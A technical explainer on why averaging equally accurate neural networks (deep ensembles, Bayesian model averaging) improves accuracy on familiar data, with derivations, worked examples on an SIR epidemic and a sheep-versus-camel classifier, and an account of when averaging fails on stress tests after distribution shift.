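# Averaging equally accurate models: why deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging improve accuracy, and when they fail on stress tests

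## What are equivalent models, and what does it mean to average them?

Model averaging combines the predictions of several trained models into one. It is an old technique in statistics and forecasting, and it is especially easy with neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. The procedure starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so running it twice with different random seeds produces two different networks. The two usually have almost the same accuracy on new examples but make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions can improve accuracy.

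Researchers disagree about what to do with such networks. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that training data rarely single out one setting of the weights, so we should average over the many settings that fit well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, agree that many settings fit well, but would first ask which of those models behave as the application requires. They reply to Wilson and Izmailov that averaging all the models does not necessarily beat choosing one carefully. They also suggest combining the two approaches by averaging only the models that meet a stated requirement.

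### Ties on familiar data

A predictor is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a prediction about a label $y$, such as "malignant". A classifier returns a probability for each possible label. Let $P$ be the distribution that produces the training examples, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of the predictor on the training distribution is its expected loss there:

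$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the accuracy. Another common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Engineers can't compute the risk exactly, so they estimate it on held-out data, which come from $P$ but aren't used in training. Data that come from $P$ are called in-distribution.

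D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of predictors that a training procedure could return with nearly equal, near-optimal risk. With an explicit tolerance $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{F}$ for all the predictors the procedure could return, one can write the set as

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon\}$$

We call the members of this set tied models. The size of $\epsilon$ is a judgement call, but sampling error gives some guidance. If a network classifies 76% of 50,000 held-out images correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and few people would choose between two networks on a smaller gap than that.

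Underspecification means that a training procedure can return many models that score equally well in validation but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) apply the term to the whole "pipeline", meaning everything an engineer does to train and validate a predictor. Wilson and Izmailov apply it to weights that the available data do not determine. The two usages overlap heavily, but the first draws attention to the checks the engineer left out, and the second to the uncertainty that remains after training.

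Models that are equally accurate on one test can differ widely on another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes an experiment in which the research team trained fifty image classifiers of one standard design, ResNet-50, on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. The fifty were practically equivalent on the ordinary validation images of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. But on some tests that used corrupted copies of the images, with pixelation, altered contrast, motion blur or changed brightness, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean images. A good result on one type of corruption also did not reliably predict a good result on another. Much larger pre-trained networks showed a similar pattern when the team varied only the seed of the last stage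 of training.

The corrupted images are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data on which a model is used. If $Q$ is the new distribution, we care about $R_Q(f)$, and a tie in $R_P$ constrains $R_Q$ only to the extent that $Q$ resembles $P$. Tied models can differ on inputs that almost never occur under $P$.

### An epidemic with two explanations

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two parameters instead of millions. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). Write $S$ and $I$ for the susceptible and infected fractions, $\beta$ for the rate per day at which one infected person passes on the disease while everyone else is susceptible, and $D$ for the average number of days an infection lasts. Then

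$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx 1$ and the second equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine only this difference, so fitting the model to them can produce any values of $\beta$ and $D$ that give the right difference.

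The height of the peak depends on something else, the product $R_0 = \beta D$, which is the number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive the standard result by removing time from the equations. The quantity $S + I - \tfrac{1}{R_0}\ln S$ stays constant throughout an epidemic, and it equals 1 at the start. Infections peak when $S = 1/R_0$, and substituting that value gives

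$$I_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

Now take two parameter pairs. The numbers are an illustration, picked for easy arithmetic, and describe no real disease.

| | $\beta$ (per day) | $D$ (days) | Early growth rate | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long infection | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| Short infection | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 51% |

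In both cases infections double about every three and a half days at first. A hospital planner with only the early counts cannot tell whether to expect nearly a third of the population to be ill at once or fewer than one person in twenty. More early counts would not help much, because the two models predict practically the same ones. But a doctor who followed a few dozen patients and recorded how long they stayed infectious could rule out one of the pairs fairly quickly.

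That last possibility is central to D'Amour and colleagues' position. The models are equally accurate only on the validation data, and someone who knows more about the problem can often find grounds to choose between them.

### Stress tests

A stress test is an evaluation of a required behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A stratified test splits the evaluation data by some attribute and scores each part separately. For example, D'Amour and Heller scored a skin-condition classifier separately for patients with different estimated skin types. Overall accuracy was stable across random seeds, but accuracy within skin-type subgroups varied more.

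A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. The same team trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Again, the seed mattered more than one would expect from standard validation. Tests on the blurred and pixelated ImageNet pictures are also shifted tests.

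In a contrastive test, the evaluator takes a single input, changes a detail that should be irrelevant, and checks whether the prediction changes. D'Amour and colleagues did this with models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, by shifting the times in a patient's record. The hour at which a hospital logs a blood test reflects how the ward works and carries little information about the patient's kidneys, so a large change in the predicted risk suggests that the model relies on hospital routine. The evaluator doesn't need the correct label, because the test compares two predictions with each other.

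Each of these tests checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify, so passing one doesn't show that a model is reliable in general. A model can pass the camera test and fail the skin-type test, for example.

### When the tied set contains a good model, and when it does not

A model can fail a stress test for two different reasons, and whether choosing among or averaging tied models could have prevented the failure depends on which reason applies. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the example of surgical ink, which doctors sometimes use to mark a suspicious lesion before photographing it. In a collection of such photographs, ink predicts malignancy, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model needs to work, such as a clinic that does not mark lesions.

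Suppose first that the lesion's appearance carries all the information in the ink. Then a network that uses the lesion and one that uses the ink can be equally accurate. If training returns the one that uses the ink, that is an underspecified failure, because the well-behaved network was just as accurate and nothing in the training procedure favored it.

Suppose instead that the ink adds information, because the doctor who drew the mark had felt the lesion or knew the patient's history, which the picture doesn't show. A model that ignores the ink then scores worse on held-out data from the same distribution, so the most accurate models all use it. This is a structural failure, which neither selecting among those models nor averaging them will remove. Fixing it requires changing the data or the training objective, or accepting lower accuracy on the familiar distribution.

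If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of models that meet the requirement, the failure is underspecified when $\mathcal{F}^* \cap \mathcal{G}$ has members and structural when it is empty. The boundary depends on $\epsilon$. Most people would call the two models tied if ignoring the ink lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but not if it lowers accuracy by five points. Real shortcuts probably fall all along this range.

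### What gets averaged

The simplest average is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks separately, each from its own random starting weights and with its own shuffling of the data, and average their predicted probabilities with equal weight:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

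Here $w_m$ stands for the weights of network $m$, one member of the ensemble. If three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a lesion is malignant, the ensemble gives their average, 0.6. The recommended default is five members. Every member trains on the whole training set, because random starting weights and data shuffling already made the networks different enough. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, which is common with other kinds of model, made results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

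Wilson and Izmailov arrive at averaging from probability theory. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $p(w)$ a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over models after the training data have been taken into account:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The MAP solution (for "maximum a posteriori") is the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density:

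$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \arg\min_w \big[-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w)\big]$$

For a classifier the first term in the bracket is the total log loss on the training examples. The second is a penalty, and with a Gaussian prior centred on zero it is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, up to a constant. That is the usual regularisation penalty, so ordinary regularised training approximates the MAP solution. It commits to one $\hat{w}$ and discards the rest of the posterior. The Bayesian model average keeps all of it and weights every model's prediction by its posterior probability:

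$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Averaging over all plausible models in this way is called marginalisation. It makes little difference when the posterior has one sharp peak, or when all the plausible weights give the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that neither condition usually holds for modern networks. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for such a network, so in practice researchers approximate it with a finite sum over chosen weights. Wilson and Izmailov regard the deep ensemble as one such approximation, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative.

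In the epidemic example, both parameter pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so if they are the only candidates, their relative posterior weights are the same as their prior weights. With equal prior weights, the average forecast for the height of the peak is about 17%, which neither candidate predicts.

These methods average predictions. Averaging weights is a different operation and can produce a much worse model. In the epidemic example, the mean of the two $\beta$ values is 0.5 and the mean of the two durations is 6 days. The resulting model has an early growth rate of about 0.33, so it doesn't fit the data that both original models fit. Averaging $\beta$ and $1/D$ instead would have preserved the growth rate of 0.2, so the result depends on how the model is parameterized. Networks from different seeds have a similar problem, since a hidden unit in one may compute something different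 from the corresponding unit in another. Averaging weights can work among nearby low-loss settings within a single training run, as in stochastic weight averaging. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWA combines the two operations by averaging weights within each of several runs, then averaging the predictions of the resulting networks.

### Better than what?

Whether an average improves on a single model depends on which single model it is compared with. The usual comparison is with a typical member, measured by the mean of the members' own scores. This comparison is relevant to someone who would otherwise train one network and use whatever came out. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows from the shape of the loss function that the average's log loss is never worse than this mean.

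D'Amour and colleagues have the best member in mind, which is harder for an average to beat. "Best member" is also ambiguous. It can mean the member that turns out to do best on the stress test, or the member that some test identified as best beforehand, which is the only kind an engineer can choose to deploy. When no such earlier test exists, an average may still be the sensible choice even if it does worse than the best member in hindsight.

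An ensemble can also be compared with a single larger network. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and an engineer could use that computation for the larger network instead. Abe and colleagues compared the average of four small networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The two had nearly identical scores, and they tended to improve on a single small network for the same images. So an ensemble can outperform every one of its members without offering any benefit over a larger network.

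## Why does averaging tied models improve accuracy on familiar data?

Averaging tied models works because some of their mistakes cancel. For squared error and log loss, the averaged prediction provably never scores worse than the mean of its members' scores. No such proof exists for accuracy, although averaging usually improves it too.

### The variance identity

Take a single example and let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct label. A perfect prediction would be 1, so the member's squared error is $(p_m - 1)^2$. Write $\bar p$ for the mean of the $M$ probabilities, and split each member's error into two parts:

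$$p_m - 1 = (p_m - \bar p) + (\bar p - 1)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations $p_m - \bar p$ add up to zero, and rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar p - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - 1)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Variance is never negative, so the average's error is never higher than the members' mean error, and it is lower whenever the members differ. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) credits Krogh and Vedelsby with proving this in 1995. The identity also holds for unequal weights that add up to one, such as posterior probabilities.

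Suppose three members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4.

| | Probability of the correct label | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Member B | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| Member C | 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| Mean of the three scores | | 0.137 | 0.415 |
| Score of the average prediction | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.357 |

The variance of the three probabilities is 0.047, the difference between 0.137 and 0.090. Members A and B both beat the average on this example, which the identity allows because it only compares the average with the mean score. C may be the best of the three on the next example.

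Ties make the comparison more favourable. Average both sides of the identity over the whole training distribution, and suppose that the best and worst members differ by at most $\epsilon$ in squared error. The mean member is then at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best one, so

$$R_P(\text{average}) \le R_P(\text{best member}) + \epsilon - V$$

where $V$ is the variance averaged over examples. Once the members' disagreement exceeds the gap in their scores, the average beats even the best of them. Under a distribution shift the identity still holds, but the members may no longer be tied, and then the average can lose to the best one.

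The identity also suggests how many members to train. If they come from independent runs, the expected variance among $M$ of them is $1 - 1/M$ times the variance over all possible runs. Two members therefore give half the gain of an unlimited number, five give 80% and ten give 90%. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, saw roughly this pattern when they trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations. On data like the training data, the scores stopped improving at about 10 to 20 members, and the ensembles outperformed all their individual networks.

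McAfee and Barnes scored forecasts over four ocean states with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all the labels. The ensemble improves on its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, summed over the labels. This variance depends only on the predictions, so one can measure the gain on unlabelled data.

### Log loss

For log loss the matching result is an inequality. The function $-\log p$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of a mean is at most the mean of the function's values:

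$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

In the example, the left side is 0.357 and the right side is 0.415. The two sides are equal only if every member gives the correct label the same probability. When these probabilities differ by small amounts, the gap is roughly their variance divided by $2\bar p^2$, where $\bar p$ is their average. The same variance therefore helps more on harder examples, where the average is lower, and produces a gap four times as large when the average is 0.35 as when it is 0.7.

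Unlike the gain in squared error, this gap depends on which label turns out to be correct. There is a way around that, which researchers who work on language models often use. They average the members' log probabilities instead of the probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to one:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(y)\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all labels, and it never exceeds 1. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the log loss of $q$ is lower than the mean member loss by $-\log Z$, whichever label is correct. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call this gain the spread and use it to measure disagreement. If the three-member example has only two possible labels, the pooled probability is 0.743 and the spread is 0.117.

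### Accuracy

McAfee and Barnes state the guarantee too broadly when they apply it to all proper losses, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. The error rate is proper in this sense, but it isn't convex, and averaging can make it worse.

Averaging fixes a mistake only where most of the members' total probability is already on the right answer. For example, in a two-label problem, three members might give the correct label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Two of the three choose the right label, but the average probability is only 0.4, so the ensemble chooses the wrong one. Log loss still improves, from a mean of 1.17 across the members to 0.92 for the ensemble, because the average is much less wrong than the third member.

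Majority voting has the same problem as averaging probabilities. Say three classifiers are each right 80% of the time. If no two of them ever fail on the same image, the majority is always right. But if exactly two of them give the same wrong answer on 30% of the images, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though each classifier is still right 80% of the time.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, explain why voting can at most double the members' mean error rate. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a given example. The vote can be wrong only where $W$ is at least one half. By Markov's inequality, that happens on at most a fraction $2\,\mathbb{E}[W]$ of the examples, where $\mathbb{E}[W]$ is the members' mean error rate. Some contrived ensembles reach this bound.

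Theisen and colleagues then give a condition, called competence, that rules out such cases, including the paired mistakes above. Roughly, for any margin, the examples on which the majority is right by up to that margin must be at least as common as those on which it is wrong by up to that margin. They prove that a competent ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its members are on average. When they checked real ensembles on held-out data, including neural networks and random forests (ensembles of decision trees), competence held across the tasks they tried. So on familiar data, the possibility that voting reduces accuracy is mostly a theoretical concern.

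### Predicting the gain from disagreement

Raw disagreement is a poor guide to how much voting will help. Weak models disagree often simply because they are often wrong. Theisen and colleagues therefore divide the average rate at which two members disagree by the members' mean error rate, and compare this disagreement-error ratio with the share of errors that voting removes. For a competent ensemble choosing among $K$ labels they prove that

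$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \text{share of errors removed} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

With two labels, the right-hand side is the ratio minus 1. Suppose the members are wrong on 20% of examples. If they disagree on 5%, the ratio is 0.25, and voting can remove at most a quarter of the errors. If they disagree on 30%, the ratio is 1.5, and voting must remove at least half of the errors. With ten labels, the lower bound is weaker and guarantees no improvement until the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

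The bounds are loose at intermediate ratios. A ratio of 0.9, for example, allows anything from no improvement to a 90% reduction in errors. Measurements show a closer relationship. Theisen and colleagues varied the size of the models in eight experimental settings, and in six of them the ratio and the share of errors removed had a correlation of at least 0.96. The other two settings used the same medical dataset, and the correlation there was about 0.8. The slope differed between types of model, so the ratio predicts the gain best among models of one type. An engineer who has trained two networks can estimate the ratio from a labelled test set before training more.

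The ratio was low for many modern networks. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at many widths and batch sizes, and the ratio fell below 1 only when the networks fitted their training data perfectly. It was also below 1 for 25 copies of BERT, a language model, on all seven small text-classification tasks they adapted it to. Random forests kept a high ratio even when each tree fitted its training data perfectly, because a tree stops growing at that point, while a network can always be made larger. This difference helps explain why ensembles became standard for trees long before they did for networks.

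### Where the differences come from

When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles in 2017, it was not obvious that random seeds alone would make networks different enough for averaging to help. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective*, gave an early explanation by comparing networks' predictions as well as their weights. Snapshots from a single training run, and weights sampled around its end point, made similar predictions. Networks from separate random starts had similar accuracy but disagreed on many more examples, so they had learned different functions, not just different weights for the same function.

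Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked whether ensemble members differ more because of the random seed or because of the particular training examples they saw. To separate the two effects, they made several versions of each training set by giving the examples random weights, then trained a whole ensemble on each version. Across several classification tasks, the seed accounted for most of the disagreement between members, which fits the older finding that resampling the data for each member is unnecessary.

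Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately in language models with 300 million weights. Varying either one alone produced most of the benefit of an ensemble, and varying the order helped slightly more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that varying both gave only about 4% more spread than varying the starting weights alone. Training seems to amplify almost any small difference, so a second source of randomness adds little.

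The amplification takes time, however. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Pairs that separated after 0.5% of the run had about as much spread as fully independent pairs, or up to 10% less. According to the curve they fitted, pairs that separate halfway lose about 63% of that spread. Training small modules (LoRA adapters) added to a frozen late checkpoint produced a quarter to half as much spread as continuing to train all the weights. Sharing most of a run reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble, but it also removes much of the disagreement that the accuracy gain comes from.

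### Ensembles of language models

Kim and colleagues give the strongest evidence that averaging can beat a larger network. They assumed that computing power will grow faster than the supply of text, and asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with unlimited computation. The losses below are log losses per token on held-out text, and several come from extending a fitted curve to infinity.

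| Approach | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network with the usual regularisation | 3.75 | Measured |
| One network of 300 million weights, carefully regularised | 3.57 | Measured |
| One carefully regularised network of unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Eight networks of 300 million weights | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited number of such networks | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

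These members are tied in the strict sense, since with fixed settings the loss of a 300-million-weight network varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.008. Yet an ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, more than 0.14 lower than that of one network. The remaining gain shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of members, as expected from the variance identity. The extrapolated limits are less certain than the measured values because each curve is based on four or five points, but the measured loss for eight networks is already lower than the projected limit for a single one.

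The improvement also carried over to accuracy. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. One such model answered 35.8% correctly on average, two together 38.8% and eight together 40.6%. A single model trained on about eighteen times as much of this text scored 39.2%. To avoid having to keep running all the networks, they also trained one small network on the original data and text generated by the eight-member ensemble. It kept 83% of the improvement.

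Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found, however, that when data are plentiful, most ensembles of two or three language models have a higher loss than a single larger model with the same budget. In one comparison, two models of 371 million weights each beat a single model of 759 million weights trained on the same amount of text. But the pair only tied with a model of 598 million weights that was trained on more text with the same total computation. Extra capacity adds little when a network has already trained many times on the same 200 million tokens, but it is useful when the text is new.

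Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect ensembles to become more competitive as models grow. In the public model families they measured, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement between models by roughly 24% to 37%, and reduced the error that remains after averaging by more, about 43% to 53%. If both trends continue, an ensemble will eventually be more accurate than a single model that uses the same compute.

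The size at which this happens is very uncertain. For one family, with training computation held equal, the estimates for a pair range from 20 billion to 750 billion weights per member. For another, compared on equal data and equal total size, they range from about 3 trillion to over a thousand trillion. Much of the uncertainty arises because nobody knows exactly how unpredictable natural text is, and therefore what loss a perfect model would have. The estimates are a reason to train and test larger ensembles, but a weak basis for choosing one today.

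### Forcing members to disagree

Since disagreement produces the gain, one might train models to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained the members of each ensemble together and added a loss term of adjustable strength that rewarded or penalised disagreement. They tried four versions of the term.

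The effect of rewarding disagreement depended on the size of the networks. It improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good as before or better, although it should harm them if diversity is what matters.

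This is consistent with the variance identity and the Jensen bound. Both start from the members' mean loss, and rewarding disagreement raises that loss as well as the disagreement. Abe and colleagues argue that in large networks the added loss outweighs the benefit of disagreement, because most predictions are already confident and correct. If three members each give the right label a probability of 0.99, their log loss is 0.01 and averaging gives no improvement. If one member's probability drops to 0.6, the gain from averaging rises to 0.026, but the mean member loss rises to 0.177, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.151. The other members can't offset the drop because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

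A reward that acted only on wrong predictions would avoid this harm, but applying it would require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. Abe and colleagues found that the extra disagreement fell largely on test images that an ordinary ensemble classifies correctly. Small networks have more uncertain and mistaken predictions to improve, so they can benefit overall. Abe and colleagues also found that rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of large networks that predict unbounded numbers, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

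A similar problem appeared in language models when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one member of a pair for differing from the other. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level, but the members' higher losses offset 93% to 106% of the increase. Pairs trained from independent seeds still disagreed more and had a lower pooled loss.

Using worse members can still improve an ensemble. Kim and colleagues got their best large ensembles by giving each network twice as many passes over the data and half as much regularisation as was best for a single network. Each member overfitted more, but the projected loss of an ensemble with unlimited members fell from 3.34 to 3.27. They suggest that overfitted members may learn different aspects of the data, which would make their disagreement more useful than arbitrary disagreement. Abe and colleagues found a simpler way to improve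 ensembles of image classifiers, which was to use better networks. They built over a thousand ensembles from existing networks and found that mixing designs helped slightly at a given level of member quality. Using better networks helped far more, even though those networks agreed with each other more often.

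## Why does the gain carry no guarantee on a stress test?

Averaging helps on familiar data because every tied model performs well there and their remaining errors partly cancel. D'Amour and colleagues argue in the discussion section of the 2020 preprint of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this reasoning can fail on a stress test. Some of the tied models may perform badly there, since neither training nor validation checked the behaviour that the stress test measures. An equal-weight average gives those models as much influence as the good ones. Weighting each model by its fit to the training data hardly changes this, because tied models fit almost equally well. An engineer who can recognise a good model may therefore do better to use it alone.

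An average can do worse on a stress test than a well-chosen model. How often this happens in practice depends largely on whether the averaged models fail for the same reason.

### What still holds after a shift

The Jensen bound applies to each example separately, so it also holds over any collection of images, however unlike the training data. If $Q$ is the distribution in the stress test and $f_1, \dots, f_M$ are the members, then for log loss

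$$R_Q(\text{average}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_Q(f_m)$$

Even someone who picked the images to do the most harm could not push the average's log loss above the members' mean.

But a shift can break the tie. Write $G_Q$ for the amount by which the members' mean squared error on $Q$ exceeds the best member's, and $V_Q$ for the variance of their predictions there. The variance identity, which also survives the shift, gives

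$$R_Q(\text{average}) = R_Q(\text{best member}) + G_Q - V_Q$$

The average does worse than the best member whenever $G_Q$ exceeds $V_Q$, and when the members are not tied, $G_Q$ can be almost as large as the loss function allows.

One bound on log loss compares the average with the best member. The average probability is at least $1/M$ times any single member's probability, so the average's log loss exceeds the best member's by at most $\log M$. For five members, $\log M$ is 1.61. In a problem with two labels, giving both a probability of 0.5 yields a log loss of only 0.69, so the bound rules out very little.

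The guarantees for accuracy are even weaker. A majority vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members, but this limit has no effect once the members are wrong half the time. Theisen and colleagues' stronger guarantee requires competence, a condition they checked on familiar data but that can fail on other data.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has to tell sheep from camels, and in the training photographs the sheep nearly always stand on grass and the camels on sand. Five networks are equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs. Three of them rely on the background and two on the animal's shape. The stress test consists of photographs of sheep on sand and camels on grass. To keep the arithmetic simple, each network's probability for the correct label is the same on every stress-test photograph.

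| | Probability of the correct label | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three background networks | 0.10 | 0% | 2.30 |
| First shape network | 0.95 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Second shape network | 0.70 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Mean of the five scores | | 40% | 1.46 |
| Score of the average prediction | 0.39 | 0% | 0.94 |

The average is wrong on all of these photographs, although its members average 40% accuracy. Its log loss is well below the members' average, consistent with the Jensen bound, but far above the best member's. Always answering 0.5 would have produced a lower loss. A majority vote of the five members also picks the wrong label, three to two, and averaging their log probabilities gives the correct label a probability of only 0.36.

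The members' squared error is on average 0.50 higher than the best member's. Averaging their predictions lowers this error by the variance of the predictions, which is 0.13, so the ensemble's error is still 0.37 higher than the best member's.

How much this matters depends on how common photographs with reversed backgrounds are. Suppose each network is right on 95% of ordinary photographs and the average is right on 97%. The average then has higher overall accuracy than the first shape network only if fewer than about 2% of the photographs have a reversed background, and higher accuracy than a network picked at random only if fewer than about 5% do.

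The five networks disagree strongly on the reversed photographs. An engineer can measure this disagreement without labels and could use it to pick out photographs for a person to check. But the networks disagree only because two of them rely on shape. If all five relied on the background, they would agree on the wrong answer with high confidence.

### When only one member has the weakness

D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which averaging should help a great deal. They analysed random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer that keeps its random starting weights while training fits only the output layer. Models with different random features had practically the same risk on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the mean of the inputs in the direction that most harms one particular model. That model's risk roughly tripled, while models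 with independent random features did almost as well as before.

They did not average these models, but we can estimate what averaging would do. Say that each of five models starts with a squared error of 1, and that the shift adds 2 to the error of the targeted model and nothing to the others. If $a$ is the amount by which the shift moves the targeted model's predictions away from the truth, then $a^2 = 2$. The average's predictions move by only $a/5$, which adds $a^2/25 = 0.08$ to its squared error. (This assumes that the added error is unrelated to the errors already there.)

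Someone who knew the models were being averaged could aim the shift at the average instead. D'Amour and colleagues show that the errors of two independently drawn models are nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. Suppose the five models' most sensitive directions are also at right angles to each other. The most harmful shift of the same size must then spread over all five directions. It adds $a^2/5 = 0.4$ to the average's squared error, which is more than the 0.08 added by a shift aimed at one model, but still a fifth of the harm to a single targeted model.

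Averaging helps in this example because the models' most sensitive directions are at right angles to each other. If all five models were most sensitive in the same direction, a shift in that direction would harm them equally, and the average would have the same added error as each of them. The sheep-and-camel networks are closer to this case, since three of the five have the same weakness.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

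Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a decomposition that covers both cases. Imagine repeating the whole training procedure many times, with fresh training data and fresh randomness, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all the repetitions. For squared error, the expected loss of an average of $M$ models on the shifted distribution is

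$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y) + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}(x) + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}(x)\Big]$$

The bias is $y - \bar f(x)$, the error of the mean prediction. The variance measures how much a single model's prediction changes between repetitions. The covariance measures how much two members' predictions change together. Ramé and colleagues mostly study averages of weights, which need a further term that grows with the distance between the members' weights. Averages of predictions don't need this term.

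It helps to rearrange the expression as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{cov} + \frac{\text{var} - \text{cov}}{M}$$

Adding members shrinks only the last part, so the squared bias and the covariance would remain even with an unlimited number of members. Members trained on the same data usually have some covariance, even when their seeds are independent, because the peculiarities of that data affect all of them.

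We can apply this to the sheep and camel example with the training set fixed, so that only the seed varies and the covariance is zero. We assume that on reversed photographs, background networks give the correct label a probability of 0.1 and shape networks give it 0.9. The table compares a training procedure that produces a background network in 60% of runs with one that does so in 10%. These numbers are also invented.

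| | Background network in 60% of runs | Background network in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction over all runs | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Squared bias | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Expected squared error, one network | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Expected squared error, five networks | 0.37 | 0.04 |
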